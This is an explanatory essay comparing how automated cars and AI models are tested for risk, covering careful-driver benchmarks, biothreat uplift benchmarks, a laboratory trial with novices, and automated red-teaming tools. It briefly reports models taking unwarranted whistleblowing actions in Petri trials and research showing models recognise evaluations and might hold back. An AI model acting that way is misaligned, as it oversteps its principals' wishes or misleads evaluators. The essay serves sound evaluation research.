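No single time-to-collision threshold separates preventable cut-ins from unpreventable ones. Testers using a threshold of 2 seconds would count a preventable cut-in at 5 m/s as critical and overlook an unpreventable one at 15 m/s that starts with a time to collision of 2.3 seconds.

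Under a separate formula in the main text of the Regulation, the system must avoid the crash if the time to collision exceeds *v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m across the lane marking. This applies if the other car keeps a constant, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The formula corresponds to braking at 6 m/s² after an effective delay of 0.35 seconds, with *v* as the closing speed in m/s. At 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds. In the example, the wheel reaches the 0.3 m point 1.1 seconds after the lane change began, ignoring the width of the marking. The gap is then 12.75 m and the time to collision 1.28 seconds, so the automated car has to avoid a crash that the fixed-delay driver would have had. The annex allows for such cases, stating that automated systems are expected to prevent some collisions that people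 can't.

"Performance model 2" anticipates the cut-in, reacting as soon as the other car is moving towards the automated car's lane and would, at their present speeds, enter it before the automated car had passed. In the example, this is true from the first sideways movement, when the gap is 23.75 m. The gap falls to 16.25 m during the reaction time of 0.75 seconds. The model then brakes at up to 4 m/s² in ordinary situations and up to 6 m/s² in emergencies. Even 4 m/s² is enough in this case, because the gap shrinks by only about 14.1 m more before the cars' speeds match. The model therefore avoids a collision that the other careful-driver model could not prevent.

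### How careful are the careful drivers?

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) compared both models with real people. They reconstructed 38 cut-ins from an American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. All were near-crashes in which the driver had braked just in time. They removed the driver's braking from each record and let the models respond instead.

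| | Real drivers | Fixed-delay model | Anticipating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of braking compared with the real driver | – | Later in 27 of the 34 cases in which it braked; median 0.5 s later | Earlier in 28 of 38; median 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

When the researchers simulated a driver who did nothing, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a crash, so those 24 required a reaction. The fixed-delay model failed in 3 of them. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly, and the model took as long to respond as it would have to a slow lane change. The anticipating model was instead overcautious. In five cases it braked more than 2 seconds before the real driver, and once it reacted to a vehicle two lanes away.

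The real drivers avoided every crash partly because the researchers used only near-crashes. This probably matters little, because only 3 of the 685 events they started from were crashes. They also note that their drivers were younger than average and probably not especially careful, which makes the fixed-delay model's late braking look worse. With only 38 cut-in cases, the study can't show how the models perform in general. But it does show that a number in a regulation doesn't necessarily reflect what a competent driver can do. A regulator may excuse crashes that ordinary drivers avoid if it relies on the fixed-delay model, or demand more than any person could do if it relies on the anticipating model.

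Both models also classify a collision as either preventable or unpreventable, even when the outcome is close. In the worked example, the fixed-delay driver would have avoided the crash by reacting a tenth of a second sooner. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) instead estimates the probability that a skilled and attentive driver crashes in a given scenario. Regulators would then have to choose the probability above which a collision counts as unpreventable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that results for the Regulation's scenarios also depend on how engineers choose the parameters, and that the size of this effect varies with the driver model and the test criteria.

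The careful driver has nevertheless become more important as a benchmark. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. These systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). The proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept, not a fixed formula. Manufacturers would explain how they define the driver and could combine several approaches, none of which the guidance presumes to be better.

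### Critical for whom?

One objection to criticality-based testing is that a scenario is critical only for a particular system, because the simulator's record includes the behaviour of the car under test. A cut-in that is an emergency for a car that follows closely is harmless for one that leaves a long gap. Engineers who search for one car's worst cases therefore get a list of that car's weaknesses. Another car, or the same car after a software update, may pass every test on the list and fail elsewhere.

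A reference driver answers part of this objection. The line in the table above depends only on the traffic and the model driver, so every manufacturer faces the same cases. The drawback is that these are the cases people find hard. The fixed-delay driver is also unaffected by glare, so the formula would not lead testers to a cut-in at sunset. A common set of cases is therefore suitable for comparing systems, but engineers still need a separate search for each system, repeated after major changes, to find its own faults.

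### The critical steps of an attack

AI evaluators also leave out most of what they could test. Gekker and colleagues want them to keep the bottlenecks, the hardest steps and whatever lets an attacker work on a much larger scale.

Suppose an attack has three independent steps, which an attacker completes with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 5%. The third step is the bottleneck, and the whole attack succeeds in about 4% of attempts. If a model makes one of the easy steps certain, the attack's success rate rises to 4.5%. If it instead raises the probability of completing the hard step to 50%, the success rate rises to about 40%, so an evaluator with time for one test should choose the hard step.

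This calculation would miss a model that lets the attacker try a thousand targets instead of one without making any step more likely to succeed, so scale needs its own criterion. The hardest step may also not be a bottleneck if attackers can buy a finished tool that does it.

Gekker and colleagues' rule works like a criticality metric, except that it doesn't produce a number. Experts decide what counts as a bottleneck, which differs between an insider and a stranger.

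Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for evaluating cyberattack capabilities draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Its researchers condensed these into seven typical attack chains, identified the costly steps in each, where AI could save attackers the most, and assembled 50 challenges. Cost is a better basis for choosing test cases than intuition because analysts can measure it and debate the figure. But the records contain only attempts that somebody noticed, made with the models of the time. A step that was too difficult for those models may hardly appear in the data, yet become the most important one when a better model arrives.

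### Prompts chosen for uplift

The biothreat benchmark applies the idea to single prompts. Ackerman and colleagues cut more than 7,000 candidates to 1,010, looking for prompts that could reveal uplift. They had little use for a prompt that any beginner could answer with a search engine, however alarming it sounded, because a model's correct answer would not show that the model had added anything.

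This filter resembles the line in Regulation 157, since both compare a case with what people can do without the system. But the Regulation's driver has fixed reaction times, while the resources of a person without the model keep changing. Suppose that 10% of beginners can answer a certain prompt with a search engine and 60% can with a model, an uplift ratio of 6. Two years later, better search tools let 50% of beginners find the answer without the model. The uplift has fallen to 1.2 although the model has not changed, and the prompt is no longer very informative. The low ratio is not reassuring, because beginners are now five times as likely to find the answer by searching.

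Once every new model answers nearly all of the 1,010 prompts well, the benchmark can't show which model is more dangerous. The prompts that would distinguish the models might concern harder tasks that nobody thought to include. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that threshold assessments based on fixed benchmarks can become obsolete within months. Evaluators would therefore have to repeat the uplift check regularly, on rejected candidates as well as accepted ones, because a single check identifies only what was diagnostic at the time.

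Earlier studies cited in the same report show why the filter was useful. In those studies, GPT-4 correctly answered 60% to 75% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, while a range of models gave people no significant uplift over the internet alone. A high score on dangerous-sounding questions can therefore be a poor measure of danger, which is the problem vehicle engineers are meant to check for under condition TD2. The finding doesn't show that current models are harmless, because the models studied are far behind today's.

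### Automated search for failures in AI models

Evaluators can also use software to search for critical cases. The program generates an input, runs the model on it, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next input. In a driving simulator, the same loop can adjust a number, such as increasing a speed by 1 m/s. Text can't be changed in numeric steps, so evaluators usually have a second language model rewrite the prompt. Often a third model judges the answer, and its score takes the place of the criticality metric.

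Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, lets a researcher describe a test situation in a few sentences. An "auditor" model then plays the user, invents tools and their outputs, and talks to the model under test over many turns. The auditor can return to an earlier point and try another line of questioning if the first leads nowhere. A judge model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. In a first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 such descriptions. Some models tried to report their supposed employers for wrongdoing even when the act was plainly harmless, such as pouring clean water into the sea. A test designer who considered only dangerous situations would probably not have written that case.

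The conditions for driving tests also apply to misuse evaluation, but all are harder to meet. A judge that mistakes a confident but useless recipe for a dangerous one will steer the search towards more useless recipes (TD2). Somebody has to decide which score counts as a failure (TD3). Nobody can map the separate regions of failures in a space of sentences, so a search that finds none is weak evidence that none exist (TD4). Repeating the search with a different auditor model helps, provided the two models don't miss the same failures.

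For misuse, though, a search has an advantage over random sampling, because attackers search too. Its value depends on whether the evaluators search with at least as much effort and skill as the expected attacker.

### Is there a careful driver for AI?

The closest counterpart to the reference driver is a novice with a search engine. The sample text in *STREAM (ChemBio)* partly specifies such a person by giving the attackers' education and budget. Liu and colleagues go further and include precisely specified human baselines among their principles for biosecurity benchmarks, because without them nobody can tell how much a new model adds to what people could already do.

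A reference of this sort exists, but only as a description that each evaluator has to fill in. Anyone can run the fixed-delay driver and get the same line, because its delays and braking are written down. No comparable numbers describe the novice, so evaluators have to recruit people, give them a task and a time limit, and see how they do. Another team with other volunteers will get a different baseline. The driver models show that exact numbers can still be unrealistic, but Olleja and colleagues could discover the error because the numbers were written down. That would be much harder with a reference that exists only in words.

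The driving reference also sets a minimum, while the misuse reference sets a maximum. An automated car has to do at least as well as the careful driver, so a reference that is too weak lets bad cars through. With misuse, the worry is that a novice with the model does much better than a novice without it. If the comparison group is too skilled, or has better tools than the attackers would, the model seems to add little and a dangerous one may look safe.

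Evaluators also have to decide whether the novice's search tools include earlier AI models. Gekker and colleagues mention the option of setting a threshold at abilities beyond those already available to attackers. That is reasonable for judging what a single release adds. But if five releases in a row each make attackers 1.3 times as effective as the one before, no single step looks large, though together they make attackers 3.7 times as effective. A baseline with a fixed date, such as a novice with the search engines of 2022, would show the whole increase. Evaluators could keep using results collected from volunteers that year, but for a new task they would have to recreate search tools that have since changed.

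## What a test result says about real risk

A test records one run, but the people who ordered it want to know something broader, such as whether a car is safe on motorways or whether a model would help someone carry out an attack. Answering such questions takes two inferences. The first concerns fidelity and holds if the test reproduces everything that affects the outcome and the system behaves in the test as it does in use. The second, aggregation, turns many results into one statement about the system and holds if the rule for combining them reflects how harm comes about.

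### Simulation, test track and road

Vehicle engineers divide their tests among three settings, because no single setting offers realism, control and large numbers.

| Setting | What is real | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Often only the driving software | Thousands of runs, and crashes do no harm | The sensors, tyres and other drivers are models that may be wrong |
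| Test track | The car, its sensors and the road surface | Engineers can repeat a manoeuvre exactly | Few runs, with dummies in place of people |
| Public road | Everything | Unexpected events | Engineers can't choose what happens |

Engineers can also replace some physical components of a test with virtual ones, as Neurohr and colleagues describe. For example, a real braking system can respond to simulated traffic.

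Condition TX1 in their list requires engineers to validate the simulation environment, all its models and the interactions between them. To validate a model of the brakes, they can repeat a simulated manoeuvre on a track and compare the measurements. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² and the real one at 7 m/s². From 30 m/s (108 km/h), the simulated car stops in 56 m and the real one in 64 m. This 8 m error doesn't matter if the simulated car passes a test with 20 m to spare, but if it passes with only 5 m to spare, the real car would fail. Engineers therefore have to decide what they will use the simulator for before they can say how accurate it must be.

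A simulator can be wrong even when each of its models is accurate on its own. One model might correctly predict how much spray a lorry throws up, and another how a radar performs on a dry day, but nobody may have measured how spray affects the radar. Comparing the simulator with real drives also checks it only in conditions in which somebody drove the real car. Neurohr and colleagues call gathering real-world data a key challenge, and in 2020 they considered simulator validation an open research question.

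The simulator must also be able to measure what the requirement covers (condition RE2). For example, a simulator whose drivers never startle can't test whether a car meets the requirement not to startle other drivers.

### Written tests and laboratory work

AI evaluators can also test in a range of settings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes the plans of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, for testing whether a model could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. G42 would begin with public benchmarks, then compare the model's answers about weapons development with what experts can do. More ambitiously, it would observe people doing realistic but safe laboratory experiments with and without the model.

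Most published results come from written benchmarks. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined the biological evaluations of eight developers. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In early 2023, models had mostly scored below human experts, but by the time of the review they scored close to the maximum on most public benchmarks.

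A low score on such a test is reassuring, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to guide a beginner through the work. A high score is ambiguous. For example, one benchmark requires models to find errors that the question writers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. The Virology Capabilities Test is more demanding. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of such experts in early 2025. Ho and Berg consider this test more informative than the others, but still hesitate to infer from a high score that a model would help an amateur.

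The format of the questions makes a large difference to scores. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to one of these benchmarks, requires open answers and more realistic work, such as finding information in files. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model.

The result changes again when people use the AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on biology benchmarks, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The tasks still required only on-screen answers, with no laboratory work.

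### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers. In 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

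The main measure was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasters overestimated how well both the novices and the models would perform.

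The models may still have helped. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although this difference could be due to chance. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

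So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

There are several possible reasons why the advantage was fourfold on screen but at most modest in the laboratory. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Manual skills may also be easier to learn by watching, since both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

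Wrong advice was another cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the participants' conversations for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Models' advice then became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. This affects how long the trial's result remains useful, because developers can correct wrong advice. If a lack of practical skill had been the only obstacle, better models might not have changed much. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also doubt that inexperience offers much protection, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher.

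Even a laboratory trial differs from an attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks and be more determined. The result could therefore overstate or understate the real risk. The trial also tested models that developers have since replaced.

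### When the system recognises the test

A test can faithfully reproduce a real situation and still misrepresent the risk if the system behaves differently when tested. The best-known example among road vehicles is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites the scandal as a warning to AI developers.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour into the software, while a language model may learn from its training data to recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models distinguish test transcripts from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both models and people did better when the transcript showed an agent using tools.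 These were mid-2025 models, and nothing suggests that newer ones are worse at it.

A model that recognises a test may still answer as well as it can, so the result is misleading only if the model also holds back. Evaluators can look for signs of this by checking whether the model does noticeably better when the same problem appears in ordinary work. Trials with people probably give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, because the questions come from real users over several weeks.

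### From many runs to one verdict

Once engineers trust the individual runs, they have to combine the results into a statement that supports the case for release (condition TE1). The simplest such statement is a pass rate based on collisions, but it discards much of what the engineers measured. PEGASUS assessed each run in four stages, which Neurohr and colleagues list as safety distances, absence of collision, causality and mitigation. The table applies these stages to four invented cut-in tests.

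| What happened | Safe distance? | Collision? | Who caused it? | Did the tested car reduce the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car kept a gap of 30 m throughout. | Yes | No | – | – |
| The car reacted late and stopped 1 m short. | No | No | – | – |
| Another car cut in too close to avoid, and the tested car slowed from 100 to 40 km/h before impact. | No | Yes | The other driver | Yes |
| The tested car swerved into its neighbour without braking. | No | Yes | The tested car | No |

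Counting only collisions would give the late reaction the same score as the safe drive, and the unavoidable crash the same score as the swerve. Neurohr and colleagues also mention a proposal to sort results into ordered categories and compare each result's category with the one engineers expected. A near miss in a supposedly easy scenario then counts as a warning.

An average also lets good results in one scenario make up for bad ones in another. If testers run each of 100 scenarios 1,000 times, a car that always passes 99 of them and always crashes in the other has a pass rate of 99%. Someone who saw only that figure would miss a deadly fault if the failed scenario was a child stepping out from behind a parked van.

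### Forty correct answers or fifty

Ackerman and colleagues give a similar example for AI, adapted from earlier work. Two models answer 100 questions about biological threats. Model 1 gets 40 right and model 2 gets 50, so model 2 looks more dangerous. They divide the questions into ten portfolios of ten, each measuring a different aspect of risk. Model 1 gets four questions right in every portfolio. Model 2 gets every question right in the five portfolios on accuracy and novelty, but none in the five on potential damage and uplift.

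They ask which model is the greater risk and leave the question open. The answer depends on how the aspects combine.

| Rule | Model 1 | Model 2 | Appears more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 40% | 50% | Model 2 |
| Weakest portfolio | 40% | 0% | Model 1 |
| Strongest portfolio | 40% | 100% | Model 2 |

The weakest portfolio is the right measure if an attacker needs every kind of help, because accurate and novel answers are of little use if they add nothing to what the attacker could find elsewhere. The strongest portfolio is a better measure if the portfolios represent separate ways to cause harm and one is enough. Using the total means assuming that a gain in one portfolio makes up for an equal loss in any other, which is hard to justify in either case.

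### The biothreat pilot

In the third paper on their benchmark, Ackerman and colleagues tested it on an unnamed, openly available model. The model refused about 8% of the prompts. After removing refusals, duplicates and irrelevant answers, they had 942 responses for 15 experts to rate. The panel included microbiologists, biological weapons specialists and experts on covert operations by terrorists and states. Each expert rated about 200 to 400 responses for accuracy, completeness and danger to the public (0 to 10 each), novelty (0 to 5), and how likely a user would be to accept the answer instead of looking elsewhere (0 to 100).

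For each response and scale, the researchers took the median rating. They then dropped ratings more than a quarter of the scale away from it and recalculated the median, which changed the medians by less than 2%. Dropping outliers reduces the effect of typing errors, but it could also remove the rating of the one expert who noticed a danger.

They then combined the ratings into a risk score. With *S* for danger, *A* for accuracy and *C* for completeness, its core appears to be

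5*S* + *AC*/2,

which runs from 0 to 100. The paper prints a multiplication sign instead of the plus. With the average ratings (*S* = 3.43, *A* = 7.32, *C* = 4.75), multiplying gives about 298 and adding gives 34.5. The reported average is 32.8, so the sign is probably a misprint. The score then goes up for novel answers and down for answers that users would probably reject, and a higher refusal rate lowers it further.

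The researchers counted how many responses crossed a lower threshold, for cautious users of the benchmark, and how many crossed a higher one, for users who tolerate more risk.

| Measure | At or above the lower threshold | At or above the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (6 or 8) | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness (6 or 8) | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Danger (6 or 8) | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| Either dangerous, or both accurate and complete | 47.6% | 14.3% |
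| Dangerous, accurate and complete | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Risk score (55 or 70) | 10.1% | 1.6% |

They converted the last three rows into letter grades and averaged them, which gave the model a B+ at the lower threshold and an A− at the higher one. They concluded that the model currently poses a relatively low biosecurity risk.

The grades depend heavily on the grading rules. The 47.6% in the table earned a C, but under the paper's conversion table as labelled, it would earn an F, and the grade for the risk score would drop from A to B. The published grades seem to swap the boundaries for the two thresholds. The paper's breakdown by category also doesn't match the total. In every category, it lists at least 75.9% of responses as either dangerous or both accurate and complete, but the overall figure is 47.6%. The breakdown may have included answers that were accurate but incomplete.

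The pilot also had no comparison group. The researchers inferred uplift from their earlier check that ordinary searches could not easily answer the prompts. Nobody tried to use the answers, so the ratings describe the quality of the model's advice as judged by specialists. The laboratory trial shows how much such ratings can differ from what a novice achieves.

### From results to decisions

A vehicle maker presents its test results in a safety case, and Neurohr and colleagues treat testing as only one part of that case's evidence. The UN's June 2026 regulation on driverless vehicles also relies on a safety case, along with audits of the manufacturer, tests, and reports from vehicles in use. The regulation had not taken effect by early December because the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicle rules gives governments six months after notification to object.

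AI developers' capability thresholds work differently, because a developer may still release a model that reaches one if it adds safeguards. A threshold also doesn't settle what to do when the evidence is unclear, whereas a vehicle manufacturer that can't complete its safety case has no basis for approval. Anthropic took a similarly cautious approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards required at its ASL-3 level. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for biological weapons, but said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Ho and Berg think the decision was largely justified, even though they found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build such weapons.

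A numerical threshold can also be hard to interpret. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold uplift, which would require a score of 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, the largest possible uplift is fourfold and no model could reach the threshold. Anthropic didn't publish the range of scores, so readers can't tell whether the threshold was reachable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists Claude Opus 4's uplift as 2.53, which corresponds to a score of about 63%.

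Other developers compare a new model with an existing one. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with the help of either Beam or Kimi K3, a model already in use. The Kimi group had a mean score of 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. The trial involved no laboratory work, and the difference was not statistically significant. A clear result would have suggested that releasing Beam adds little to what attackers already have, but it wouldn't have shown how much more either model helps attackers than a search engine does.

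Better evidence takes more time than developers usually allow. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks for the models released in between. This works only if a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do for copies that people have already downloaded.

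### From capability to expected deaths

A threshold is easier to defend if someone has estimated how much harm crossing it would cause. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates this for one threat model, a single person or very small group engineering a virus to start an epidemic. The method uses six parameters for each of three groups of people. The table shows the central estimates for people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM field.

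| Parameter | Without the AI capabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share able to make the virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| Share whom the authorities would catch or stop | 33% | 33% |
| People who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

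The right-hand column assumes that AI enables another 10% of such graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them produce satisfactory attack plans. Across all three groups, the yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%. That adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion, the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's framework. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate and gave somewhat lower median probabilities, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

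A laboratory trial can measure only the second row. The other estimates come from case studies, comparisons with other kinds of events, and judgement. The 90% range for the yearly probability with AI is 0.15% to about 13%, so the uncertainty about the final risk is much larger than the sevenfold effect of AI. The calculation can still help find the source of a disagreement, since two people who accept the same trial result may differ only about how many people would try.

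The counts from the trial by Hong and colleagues give a 95% range for AI's effect on the main measure of about 10 percentage points lower to 7 points higher. This is evidence against a ten-point rise for mid-2025 models on those tasks, although the trial couldn't rule out a doubling. It doesn't establish whether a ten-point rise would occur with influenza, which Righetti's threshold specifies, or with current models.

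### What a trace can prove

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, written in consultation with 23 experts, sets out what a developer should publish so that others can follow such reasoning. For each benchmark, the developer should name the relevant threat model, give an example question and answer, and state which results would establish or rule out the dangerous capability. It should also report what evidence would prove the overall conclusion wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, an independent body can inspect it and confirm that it exists.

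A report can meet the whole standard and still describe a poor test, because the standard covers only reporting. Readers of such a report can at least see the test's weakness. For example, if Anthropic had published its scoring range, readers would know whether a fivefold uplift was possible.

The biothreat benchmark's hierarchy links every prompt to a task an attacker would carry out. For example, the question of which weapons of mass destruction terrorist groups have historically favoured belongs to the task of choosing a weapon that suits the group's goals and abilities. These links show why the evaluators included each question and which tasks have few prompts. A critic can dispute one link without rejecting the rest, and if a new technology changes how attackers would do one task, the evaluators need to revise only that branch.

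The trace doesn't prove that the answer would help the attacker. Ackerman and colleagues told their writers that a query should be necessary for its task but need not be sufficient. The laboratory trial suggests that a model could answer every query under a task correctly and still leave a novice unable to carry it out. The trace also doesn't show that the tasks cover every route to an attack, or how many people would attempt one.

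A single failure proves more in a driving test than in a misuse evaluation. One crash in a valid simulation disproves the claim that the car is safe throughout the logical scenario, because that scenario includes the simulated case. One dangerous answer from a model proves only that the model can give it, and evaluators need evidence about the remaining steps of an attack before they can say that an attack has become more likely.
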